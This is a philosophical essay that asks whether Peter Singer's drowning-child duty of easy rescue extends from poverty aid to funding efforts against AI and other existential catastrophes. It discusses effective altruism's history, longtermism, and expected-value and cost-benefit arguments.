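# Whether the duty of easy rescue extends from aid to preventing catastrophes

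## Singer's drowning-child argument and what makes a rescue easy

The duty of easy rescue is the duty to save someone from serious harm when one can do so with little sacrifice and a good chance of success. Almost everyone accepts this duty when a child is drowning within reach, but philosophers disagree about how much further it extends. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that anyone who would save the child must also give money to save distant strangers from hunger and disease. His argument helped inspire effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Some of them now devote both to preventing catastrophes, especially those that advanced artificial intelligence might cause.

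It is unclear whether Singer's reasoning supports giving money and time to prevent catastrophes. The duty of easy rescue may extend to both preventing catastrophes and aiding people in poverty, or it may cover only aid. Some philosophers deny that either kind of giving is a rescue. On their view, a judgment about a drowning child settles little about either.

### The pond and the premises

Singer was writing in November 1971, during the war that created Bangladesh. Poverty, a cyclone and the fighting had turned at least nine million people into refugees. He used an estimate that keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, which was more than most countries, and had already spent over £275 million on the Concorde airliner.

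The pond example takes up only a few lines of the article. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. The passer-by ought to wade in, because the child will otherwise die and wading in only muddies their clothes. In a later version that Singer puts to his students, the rescuer also ruins a pair of shoes and gets to work late, and the students dismiss both concerns. David Edmonds, who has written a history of the thought experiment, retells it in an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2026). He treats the answer about the child as obvious but calls the step from the pond to charity "contentious".

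Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. It is bad when people suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. By giving to aid agencies, people in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death without any such sacrifice.
4. So they ought to give to aid agencies.

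In *Rethinking Singer*, Luczak (2025) works through every version of the argument that Singer has published and reports that most critics attack the second premise, while a smaller group attacks the third. Luczak's own objection is that the premises yield a duty to help but leave the means open, since campaigning, volunteering, giving blood or working on climate change can also prevent such deaths. That seems right, and it matters more for catastrophes than for aid. The second premise is not specific to poverty, and Singer himself applied it loosely. He thought that anyone who saw population control as the best defence against famine should pay for that instead, and he had some sympathy for people who ranked campaigning above giving. A reader could therefore replace hunger with human extinction in the first premise and run the argument again, although it is much harder to say whether the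 third premise would still be true.

### Two forms of the principle

The second premise is the strong form of Singer's principle. In Singer's article, sacrificing something of "comparable moral importance" means causing something about as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or giving up some good that matters about as much. The duty lapses if the rescue would require any of these, so the principle does not require anyone to steal in order to donate. Thomas Sinclair points out in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* that it is also weaker than the consequentialist rule that one must always bring about the best outcome.

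Singer's argument requires donors to keep giving until giving more would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it relieves. Singer calls this the level of marginal utility, and he accepts that donors who reached it would live in conditions very near those of a Bengali refugee.

The moderate form is that people ought to prevent something *very* bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. An online study guide to the article, *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'*, takes "significant" to separate weighty interests from trivial ones. Designer clothes are trivial, a good life for one's own child is significant, and much in between is unclear. Suppose two parents have saved $4,000 for their daughter's violin lessons, and the same money would save a stranger's life. The strong form requires them to give up the lessons, while the moderate form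 lets them keep the lessons if these are a significant part of a good life for her.

The two forms also differ in whether higher stakes require greater sacrifice. Under the strong form, the worse the thing one can prevent, the more one must be ready to give up. When the survival of humanity is at stake, it is hard to name a personal sacrifice of comparable importance. Under the moderate form, the limit on what one must give up stays the same whatever the stakes.

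Singer believes the strong form. He offered the moderate one because he thought it "surely undeniable" and because even it would require people to give away so much that the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear. The philosopher John Arthur replied that readers can decide for themselves what counts as significant. In a postscript, Singer granted that someone could treat fashionable dress as significant without being obviously irrational, and that the moderate form therefore makes the duty too easy to avoid.

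### From the pond to charity

The argument has two steps. The first is the judgment that the passer-by must save the child in the pond. The second is the claim that no difference between saving the child and giving to charity matters morally. Sinclair distinguishes two ways of defending the second step.

Singer argues from a general principle, which he illustrates with the drowning child. The principle also covers famine relief, because famine relief prevents something bad without too great a sacrifice. But the principle is much less obvious than the example, since someone can be certain that they should save the child and still doubt a rule that covers every preventable evil.

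Theron Pummer does not rely on Singer's principle in *The Rules of Rescue*, and Peter Unger mostly did not in the earlier *Living High and Letting Die*. Both start with cases like the pond and change one detail at a time, such as moving the victim a thousand miles away or adding other people who could help but won't. After each change, they ask whether doing nothing has become acceptable. If no such change makes it acceptable, giving to charity and rescuing the child are alike in every way that matters morally.

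A defender of catastrophe prevention who argues from Singer's principle needs to know only whether a contribution prevents something bad and how much the giver must sacrifice. Arguing by comparison requires checking every difference between the contribution and the pond rescue, and some of those differences are larger for a gift that might avert an AI catastrophe than for a gift that buys mosquito nets.

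### Helping, and reasons not to

Pulling the child out is an act of beneficence, the part of morality that concerns helping others, while not pushing the child in belongs to the part that concerns not harming them. Most moral philosophers count both as duties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*. Bernard Gert is an exception. He holds that only the rules against causing harm bind everyone, and that helping is an ideal unless one's job or role demands it. Murphy (2020) observes in *Help and beneficence* that such minimal views have difficulty with emergencies in which a stranger's life can be saved with almost no sacrifice. A view that puts no limits on whom one must help avoids this difficulty but faces the problem of how much people must sacrifice, which Murphy calls intractable.

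This leads to the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral view is mistaken because it requires too much sacrifice. A nurse who already gives away a fifth of a modest salary could give more and still live decently, so the strong form requires more, and after that more again. Singer accepted the implication. He wrote that, given how much suffering there is, people ought to be working full time to relieve it, and he could not see why this counted against the principle when it might equally count against ordinary standards. He kept the strong principle but later suggested, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that it may be wiser to ask the public for about 10 percent of income.

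Pummer describes the conflict between another person's need and one's own life more flexibly. As Sinclair explains it, a requiring reason is a consideration that counts towards making an act obligatory. The child's danger is a requiring reason to wade in. A permitting reason can make it acceptable not to help, without making it obligatory not to. If a current in the pond might well drown the rescuer, that risk would be a permitting reason, so the passer-by could either go in or stay on the bank without doing wrong. Pummer counts personal sacrifice, autonomy and special ties to particular people or causes as permitting reasons. A requiring reason weakens as the chance of saving the person falls.

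This vocabulary helps sort the disputes, because "people don't have to give to this cause" can mean either that the cause creates no requiring reason or that it creates one but the cost of giving outweighs it.

### What makes the rescue easy

Definitions of an easy rescue vary, and *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* compares several ways to limit the sacrifice required of the rescuer. Singer's limit is relative, since it depends on how much good the sacrifice does. Tim Scanlon's is absolute, and the duty holds when the sacrifice is slight or at most moderate. The paper combines the two, so that the sacrifice must be both bearable in itself and small relative to the benefit.

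A second disagreement is about how likely a rescue must be to succeed. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* defines an easy rescue by a small *expected* cost to the rescuer and a large *expected* benefit to the person in danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an influential list of conditions for a duty to help, including that the helper's action is *likely* to prevent the loss. Rescuing the child from the pond meets both standards, but a long shot can meet the first and fail the second. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people has an expected benefit of 8,000 lives, though it will almost certainly save nobody. Keeping the term "easy rescue" for acts with a good chance of success leaves open whether people also have a duty to take long shots.

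The pond passes all these tests, and it has other features besides:

- The cost is low.
- Success is nearly certain, since the water is shallow.
- The rescuer has a particular person in view.
- That person is near.
- The emergency happens once, and then the rescuer walks on.
- Nobody else is there to help. (Singer's few lines leave this out. In the Blog of the APA interview, Edmonds has the passer-by look round for a parent or babysitter and find no one.)

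Singer states the first of these outright in his principle. He covers the second only through the phrase "in our power to prevent", which doesn't specify how likely prevention has to be. In the postscript, he does write that nobody has an obligation to give aid unless the aid is likely to be effective, but he is discussing countries that refuse to slow their population growth, and he does not develop the remark.

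Singer's principle omits the other four features, two of them deliberately. He argued that it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away, and that other people standing idle round the pond would not reduce anyone's obligation to go in. He says much less about whether it matters that the rescuer sees a particular victim or that the emergency happens only once.

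A case can lack some of these features and still be a rescue. Sinclair imagines George, who dials a wrong number from New York and reaches Roman, a stranger in Massachusetts. During the call, Roman collapses with a ruptured aneurysm. George is hundreds of miles away and cannot see Roman, but it would still be wrong for him not to call an ambulance.

### A malaria gift and an AI safety gift

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why extinction alone is too narrow a definition. A nuclear war from which civilisation never recovered, or a worldwide dictatorship that never ended, could be about as bad while leaving people alive. Greaves lists advanced AI, nuclear weapons and synthetic biology among the possible sources of such risks. A disaster that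 killed ten million people would be horrifying, but it would not be existential if the world recovered.

Greaves also notes that philosophers dispute whether early extinction would be enormously bad, partly because they disagree about the value of people who would never be born. This makes the first premise less secure than it was in 1972, when Singer told anyone who doubted it to stop reading. The deaths of everyone now alive would be bad on almost any view, so the dispute is about the loss of all later generations.

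An AI safety contribution is money or work given to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. It might be a donation to a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a career in research on keeping such systems under human control. The table compares an AI safety donation and a donation for mosquito nets with rescuing the child from the pond.

| Feature of the pond | Malaria gift | AI safety gift |
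|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Yes, for one gift | Yes, for one gift |
| Near-certain success | Fairly likely, if the gift is large enough and the charity is good | Unknown, and probably very unlikely for any one donor |
| A particular person in view | No | No, and some of the people at stake do not exist yet |
| Nearness | Usually far away, but the need is present now | The danger may reach the donor's own street, at an unknown date |
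| A single occasion | No, the need returns every year | One catastrophe to avert, but no obvious point at which to stop giving |
| No other helper | No, millions of people could give | No, and some of the others have far more power over the outcome |

The two gifts differ most in their chance of success. *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* estimates that a few thousand dollars to a charity recommended by the evaluator GiveWell can save a child's life. No comparable price exists for averting an AI catastrophe. The study guide says that a passer-by who cannot tell whether the child is drowning or playing may still have to wade in, provided the chance of helping is high enough to justify the sacrifice, but it does not specify how high. An AI safety donor may face what Pummer calls risky diffusion, a small chance of saving a whole group together with a large chance of saving no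 one.

An AI catastrophe could kill donors and their families, so distance, a standard excuse for not giving to the poor abroad, is a weak excuse for not helping to prevent one. However, many of the people at stake are distant from donors in time.

Each gift costs the donor little, but giving every month for forty years adds up to a large sacrifice. The other bystanders at Singer's pond have merely failed to wade in, whereas with AI the others who could help include the companies building the systems and the governments that could restrain them.

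## How Singer and early effective altruists came to extinction risk

In his 1972 article, Singer told people to give but not which charities would save the most lives, and for decades few people tried to find out. In 2007 two former hedge fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell to do so. In 2009 Singer restated his argument for a general audience in *The Life You Can Save*, and the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

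When the tenth-anniversary edition of the book came out, Singer told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the number of people in extreme poverty had fallen from 1.4 billion to 736 million since the first edition. He was replying to people who think aid is wasted. People who work to prevent extinction have no such figure, because a catastrophe that doesn't happen looks the same whether or not anyone prevented it.

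### From giving to comparing causes

In a Blog of the APA interview about *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025), his history of the pond case, David Edmonds credits the philosopher Derek Parfit with helping to shape effective altruism. Singer says in *Exploring Effective Altruism at Congreso Futuro 2024* that the founders had read his article and "rightly added" an emphasis on evidence and reason. MacAskill told Singer in an interview for Singer's newsletter that he had believed since his teens in a duty to give much more. Meeting people who lived on £9,000 a year and had pledged the rest helped him act on that belief. He now lives on about £20,000 a year and gives away everything above that.

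The emphasis on evidence led effective altruists to ask which ways of helping do the most good. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, says in its guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that it owes its existence to a chart that Ord passed on. The chart ranked health treatments by how much ill health they prevent per dollar, and the best prevented about 60 times as much as the median. Mistakes in the underlying analysis exaggerated the top result, but the top treatments still ranked highest after the mistakes were corrected.

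Unlike the passer-by at the pond, a donor who has seen such a chart has reason to look for where their help would do more good, and there is no obvious reason to limit the search to human disease. 80,000 Hours went on to consider factory farming, which it says kills around a trillion animals a year, and then future generations, who can't vote or buy anything.

### Asteroids and future generations

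In August 2013 Singer published *Preventing human extinction* with Nick Beckstead, a philosopher in the young movement, and Matt Wage, a former student who had gone into finance to give more away (Beckstead, Singer and Wage 2013). The essay begins with asteroids, where both the danger and the remedy are fairly clear. NASA has tracked most of the large ones nearby, and if one were heading for Earth, there could be time to deflect it, perhaps with a nuclear strike. The chance of an extinction-sized impact this century is around one in a million. The essay also lists other threats, including engineered diseases, nuclear war and "dangerous future technologies", but it does not name AI.

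They argue that low odds do not excuse inaction, since no sane person would ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor. In their view, people should reduce a catastrophic risk if they can do so at an acceptable cost. They measure how bad a risk is by multiplying the probability of the outcome by its badness, so if extinction is bad enough, even a tiny reduction in its probability does a great deal of good.

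In their view, the worst part of extinction would be the loss of all future generations, which would be far worse than billions of painful deaths. They ask readers to suppose that the Toba supervolcano, which may have brought humanity's ancestors close to extinction about 70,000 years ago, had killed them all. The victims' suffering, they argue, would have been trivial compared with the loss of the roughly 100 billion lives lived since.

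Some readers will object that people who never exist cannot miss anything. Beckstead and colleagues answer with the case of a woman who knows that any child she conceives in the next few months will suffer and die very young. Conceiving then would be bad for the child. But if existence can harm people and never benefit them, having any child seems wrong, since every child runs some risk of misery and nothing could outweigh it. Arthur Schopenhauer and David Benatar accepted that conclusion. Beckstead and colleagues infer instead that existence can be a benefit. That inference is a little hasty, because someone could think a child's likely happiness offsets the risk of misery and still see no reason to create happy people for their own sake.

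The essay starts from something like Singer's principle, with "acceptable cost" in place of the clause about comparable sacrifice. But its argument depends mostly on multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of lives at stake. If only people now alive count, the asteroid risk comes to 8,000 expected deaths in a century, fewer than malaria causes in a week. The case becomes overwhelming only when later generations count too. 80,000 Hours offers a deliberately oversimplified figure of a million future generations. If each were as large as today's population, the same risk would amount to eight billion expected lives lost.

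So the argument relies far more on maximising expected good than on rescue. Wading into the pond will almost certainly save a child who already exists, whereas asteroid defence will almost certainly prove unnecessary, and most of the people it might protect do not exist yet.

In *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) tried to persuade readers who doubt that possible people matter. On what they call the prior existence view, the only people who count are those who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On the total view, adding a happy life makes the world better. Someone who finds the prior existence view more plausible could still be mistaken, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest giving a possible life some weight, for example a tenth of that given to a similar existing life. In the asteroid calculation, that reduces eight billion to roughly 800 million,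 which is still far more than 8,000. A much smaller fraction would support the same conclusion. But they add that reducing the risk is often highly cost-effective only if people have some understanding of what would reduce it.

### Singer's doubts

People have that understanding for asteroids, but Singer thought in 2015 that they lacked it for AI. He told the journalist Dylan Matthews (*Peter Singer interview*) that he could see how one would find an asteroid and deflect it, but found it "very hard to see" what anyone could do at that stage about a takeover by AI. His 1972 argument lacked its third premise when applied to AI, since he knew of no gift that would prevent the harm. His remark is now dated, because donors at least have projects to choose from, with around 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control by 80,000 Hours' estimate.

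In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Singer wrote that if some other conscious, intelligent life replaced humanity, that would not in itself be catastrophic from an impartial point of view. Even if machines killed everyone alive, he reasoned, those deaths would be a very small part of the loss that Parfit and the philosopher Nick Bostrom see in the end of intelligent life. He thought it mattered more whether the machines would promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Singer was not recommending that gamble, but his reasoning gives the people now alive, whom a rescuer would think of first, very little weight in the case for AI safety.

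Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety 'Rather Speculative Long-Termism'?* (2019) quotes Singer as saying that effective altruism "has moved too far". He was happy for people to fund AI safety if they wished, but did not think it worth large-scale investment when other causes would do more good. On a podcast that 80,000 Hours summarises in *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, he also worried that the movement would become known mainly for extinction risk, which would appeal to fewer people than poverty or animal suffering. That worry is about recruitment, and it could be correct even if everyone had a duty to help prevent extinction.

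The 2013 essay raised but did not answer the question of whether the best way to reduce the risk of extinction might be to help people alive today. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) comes close to saying yes. The title is Parfit's phrase for the idea that the next few centuries will decide whether humanity survives to spread through the galaxy. Singer grants that this could be true but fears what people might use it to justify, citing what Lenin and Stalin justified by appeal to Marx. He recommends ways of reducing the risk that also benefit present and near-future people. He argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to help as almost anything else if this is the hinge of history, and will have been worth doing even if it isn't.

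The second half of that claim is uncontroversial, but the first half needs evidence, and the essay offers none. When it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that poverty relief was extremely unlikely to reduce the risk as effectively as targeted work such as AI safety research. It would be surprising if mosquito nets, which donors choose because they save children cheaply, were also the best protection against an AI that its makers could not control. Singer could make the weaker claim that, among measures that reduce the risk, people should prefer those that also have benefits now. Disease surveillance would qualify, and work on making today's AI systems more reliable might too. Another reader thought the comparison with communism was too broad, because someone could have raised the same alarm about the young Singer's concern for billions of farmed animals.

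His later statements are milder. In July 2024 he answered questions on the same forum, in a thread that begins *What are the most critical mistakes the animal advocacy movement risks making*. He thought the movement's biggest error was emphasising longtermism too much. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. But he was "not against longtermism at all", since people neglect future beings much as they neglect distant strangers and animals. When someone asked whether there is a principled point at which to stop following expected value towards ever stranger conclusions, Singer admitted that he had no good answer, only one that was "more pragmatic than principled".

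Singer has said little about AI itself. He told the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) that highly rational AI systems might in theory conclude that the planet would be better off without humans, but he did not consider this an imminent danger. In June 2025 he was a guest on The Trajectory's *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, part of a series about which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. He therefore takes the long-run future and AI's part in it seriously, but he would still direct new recruits to extreme poverty and factory farming. He does not say in any of these statements that people must fund AI safety as they must save the drowning child.

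### The movement turns to AI

Many of the people Singer had inspired went further. 80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014. In 2016, after a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected, the organisation concluded that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes. It now ranks the risks from advanced AI above every other problem. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, reported in September 2025 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation Karnofsky had helped run, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Without the foundation's other spending for comparison, that figure doesn't show how far priorities had shifted.

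In the memo *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), MacAskill reported that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Some people expected effective altruism to fade away, and others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill proposed that the movement work on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including the welfare of AI systems and the danger of AI-enabled coups. Work on global health and animal welfare would continue, but perhaps 30 percent or more of what the movement teaches would concern these newer causes.

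Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observed in May that many longtermists had shifted their focus from extinction towards other dangers from AI, such as a small group seizing extreme power. Hutchinson saw some good reasons for this. AI systems understand human goals better than many people expected, and American politics looks less able to restrain whoever controls the technology. But Hutchinson suspected that some of the change, including Hutchinson's own, came from following the general mood.

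MacAskill replied with a survey of 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth. He acknowledged that the sample was tiny. He also estimated that AI safety still received perhaps ten to a hundred times as much money and labour as work on concentration of power did.

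In the reply that matters more for the comparison with the pond, MacAskill argued that AI safety is about who will guide the future, not whether there will be one. He put humanity's chance of surviving past 2100 after an AI takeover at over half, and perhaps 80 percent or more, and thought that in most such scenarios people would be fairly content with the arrangement. Tristan Katz, another participant, saw compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. If MacAskill is right, much of what a contribution to AI safety might prevent is a loss of control that many of its victims wouldn't mind, which is hard to call serious harm. The word "rescue" fits much better if Katz is right, because the contribution might then prevent billions of deaths.

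### The same principle or a new one

MacAskill denies that he has switched from effective altruism to AI. In the memo he says he is following effective altruism's principles by looking for the top priorities in a changing world and working where he can add the most. The history of 80,000 Hours supports his account, since the same search for bigger and more neglected problems led the organization from poverty to farm animals and then to AI.

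Critics describe the turn to extinction risk as a departure from the movement's earlier work. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, recounts how a modestly funded project about poverty and factory farms came to direct over $400 million a year, while a conspicuous group of its members made the survival of civilisation their priority. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is too closely tied to AI companies and too willing to accept a future run by AI. If Williams is right, that would be a reason to doubt the movement's judgment about AI, but it would not show that preventing an AI catastrophe falls outside the movement's principles.

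Which reading is right depends on which principle one has in mind. In the *Peter Singer interview in the NYT* (2024), Singer defined effective altruism as the view, first of all, that people ought to try to make the world a better place, without all having to become saints. AI safety fits that definition easily. The duty in his 1972 article is harder to extend to AI safety. To get from the pond to the longtermist case, one has to add that people who may never exist count, and that a very small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth pursuing. Singer had accepted both additions by 2013, three years before 80,000 Hours settled on AI, so the turn cannot simply be younger followers abandoning what he taught them.

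## The case that the duty extends to preventing catastrophes

Something can be well worth doing without being a duty. Giving a kidney to a stranger does a great deal of good, yet few people think they must do it. Beckstead, Singer and Wage argued that reducing the risk of extinction is enormously valuable, but a defender of the duty still has to show that people are obliged to help reduce it. One argument for this obligation appeals to the vast number of people who might live in the future. Another counts only people alive now.

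### The argument from high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the strong form of longtermism, on which effects on the far future matter more than anything else about the most important decisions people now face. They have in mind how a society or a donor spends money and how someone chooses a career. Most of the paper is about which options are best. Near the end they argue that people also ought to choose those options, and that one need not be a consequentialist to agree:

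1. When the stakes are very high, no serious constraint stands in the way and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is near the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is near the best.

A constraint is a rule against doing certain things, such as torturing someone, even when doing them would have better results. A prerogative is a permission to give one's own interests more weight than they have from an impartial point of view. It allows someone to buy a piano when the money could have gone to a stranger.

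Greaves and MacAskill support the first premise with the example of war. People are ordinarily allowed to buy luxuries, live with their families and stay out of danger, but in a war they can lose all of these permissions. The premise still leaves room for absolute limits, perhaps including a parent's permission to save their own child and a ban on torture.

The second premise depends on estimates of how many future lives are at stake and how much spending reduces the risk. In the smallest future that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate, humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century, which comes to 10<sup>14</sup> lives. They also suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would have prevented all those lives, each $100 adds at least 100 expected lives.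 The same $100 spent on mosquito nets saves 0.025 of a life, at about $4,000 per life. The one-in-100,000 figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the AI spending would still yield 40 times as many expected lives as the nets.

Each condition in the first premise has a counterpart in the pond case. A child's life is at stake, wading in wrongs nobody, and the passer-by gives up only clean clothes. Greaves and MacAskill call the premise very similar to the moderate form of Singer's principle, but it looks closer to the strong form, since higher stakes can make a larger sacrifice "comparatively minor", and in the wartime example people risk their lives.

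The argument also goes beyond the pond case in two ways. First, the passer-by can only help or walk on, but a donor has many ways to help, and the first premise requires them to pick one near the best. If AI safety is thousands of times better than mosquito nets, someone who gives to a malaria charity has not done what they ought. For money that people have already decided to give away, catastrophe prevention therefore largely replaces aid. Second, because Greaves and MacAskill measure the stakes in expected value, the stakes can be very high even when a gift will almost certainly achieve nothing.

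Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise, arguing that people must help others often enough but may choose whom to help and how, so they have no general duty to do what is best, even when it would require little sacrifice. In *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, Richard Yetter Chappell replies with a variation on the pond. Someone is drowning, and a bystander's finger rests on a button that would send in a robot lifeguard. Refusing to press it because saving this person does nothing for music, the bystander's chosen cause, would hardly be decent. Chappell then adds a second button that supports the arts, and only the first button pressed has any effect. Some people may now think it permissible to choose the arts. But if the lifesaving button would avert a genocide, refusing to press it is plainly indecent.

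That seems right, and it is a problem for the idea that people may help wherever they like. But Chappell's button always works, and the people it saves already exist. A donation to AI safety is more like a button that almost never works, and most of the people it might benefit have not been born.

### Reasons that justify without requiring

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen accepts that the best options are usually those that are best for the far future, but doubts that people are obliged to choose them. Mogensen was responding to an earlier draft by Greaves and MacAskill, which made the bolder claim that high stakes tend to make constraints and prerogatives insignificant.

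Mogensen argues against this with a case from Scanlon. A man is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think one ought to free him no matter how many people are watching. Yet each viewer's enjoyment is worth something, so with enough viewers the total should outweigh his pain.

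One could deny that any amount of enjoyment of football outweighs the trapped man's pain. Mogensen replies with a chain of comparisons. It would be better to relieve a large group of people whose pain is slightly milder than the man's, better still to relieve a much larger group whose pain is milder again, and so on down to the annoyance of missing a match. If each step is an improvement, the last outcome, in which the man stays trapped, is better than the first, in which he is freed. Yet it is at least permissible to free him. The case also counts against the narrower premise of 2021, since the rescuer sacrifices nothing and there seems to be no constraint against freeing him.

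A critic might then compare a minute chance of survival to an hour of football. A gift to AI safety improves each person's prospects by almost nothing, and perhaps such tiny benefits cannot add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton who fought in the Second World War also did almost nothing for any particular person's prospects, and the same is true of someone who votes or reduces their carbon emissions. Yet in at least some such cases people are clearly required to act. They concede in a footnote that nobody in these examples gives up a chance to save many identified people. This hardly weakens the comparison with aid, because a donor who buys mosquito nets can't identify the children they save either.

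Mogensen agrees with them on this point. Nobody should insist on treating one dying patient when vaccinating a whole population instead would save millions. The transmitter room case is therefore a counterexample to the principle as they worded it, but it does not show that small chances of survival are too trivial to matter.

The more serious objection is about what kind of reason future people give us. Mogensen borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction, which is close to Pummer's, between a reason's justifying strength (its power to make an act acceptable) and its requiring strength (its power to make an act obligatory). Saving a life at great risk to one's own would justify breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, while playing video games would not. Yet someone who could save the life doesn't have to take the risk, even if they would otherwise be playing video games. The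 reason to save a life at great risk therefore has a lot of justifying strength but little requiring strength.

Mogensen suggests that the reason to create happy lives has justifying strength but no requiring strength, so it can make an act permissible but not obligatory. A couple may have a child even though it will burden them and their other children, but they don't have to have one, however happy the child would be. If this is right, the number of people who could live in the future creates no duty to bring them into existence, because a reason with no requiring strength still has none when multiplied by 10<sup>14</sup>. Those future lives could justify a donor in choosing AI safety over mosquito nets without obliging anyone to do so. Mogensen also describes a version on which people do have a duty to prevent lives that are not worth living. On that version, people would have a duty to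 prevent an AI dictatorship that kept people in misery, but no duty to ensure that happy people exist.

The best reply is about climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and climate policy affects which people will be born (the source of the non-identity problem). If reasons concerning such people could never require anything, governments would have little duty to limit the damage to future generations. Greaves and MacAskill consider that clearly wrong, and it does seem wrong. But the reply shows at most that we must make life go well for whoever comes later, and someone could accept that while denying that we must ensure anyone does. The reply therefore gives more support to a duty to prevent AI catastrophes that leave humanity alive but in a terrible state than to a duty to prevent extinction.

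Chappell also answers that "ought" need not mean "has a duty". Good people deciding where to give want to choose well, not just do the minimum that morality demands. This is sensible advice to donors, but it gives up the comparison with the pond, because leaving a child to drown is wrong and not merely less admirable than saving them.

### Counting only people alive now

A defender can avoid much of this dispute by counting only people who are already alive, since hardly anyone doubts that there can be a duty to save them.

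Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue along these lines in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. They think the argument from future generations would commit governments to imposing extreme sacrifices on living citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They base their case instead on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to assess rules on road safety and pollution.

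They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by Toby Ord, they put the chance of one over the next century at 17 percent or more, from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together. That gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within a decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The calculation then runs as follows:

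1. A package of measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. It includes research on AI safety, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert.
2. At least five-ninths of the world's population would die in such a catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
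3. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving one life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About $510 billion of the benefit would go to Americans alive in 2023, so the package is worth buying even if we ignore the benefits to foreigners and future generations.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds like this one, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They consider a reduction of 0.5 points more reasonable. If the true figure were 0.05 points, the benefit would be about $323 billion, less than the package might cost. Their other assumptions are cautious,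 though, and more generous ones would make the package worthwhile again.

The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified even without placing any value on future generations. For the United States, that is over $310 billion a year, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In some scenarios, the right amount exceeds 20 percent of GDP. The amount justified also depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

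Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimates the cost of saving a year of life by reducing extinction risk, which donors can compare with the cost of aid. If the 7.6 billion people alive when Lewis wrote had all died at once, they would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years of life in total. Lewis assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, or one in 10,000 a year, and supposes that $1 billion would cut one year's risk by a hundredth. Once uncertainty in the inputs is included, the average cost is $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

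That is good value by the standards of health care in rich countries, but Lewis grants that the best global health programmes are better, and the gap is large. If mosquito nets save a child for $4,000 and the child lives another 50 years, each extra year of life costs $80.

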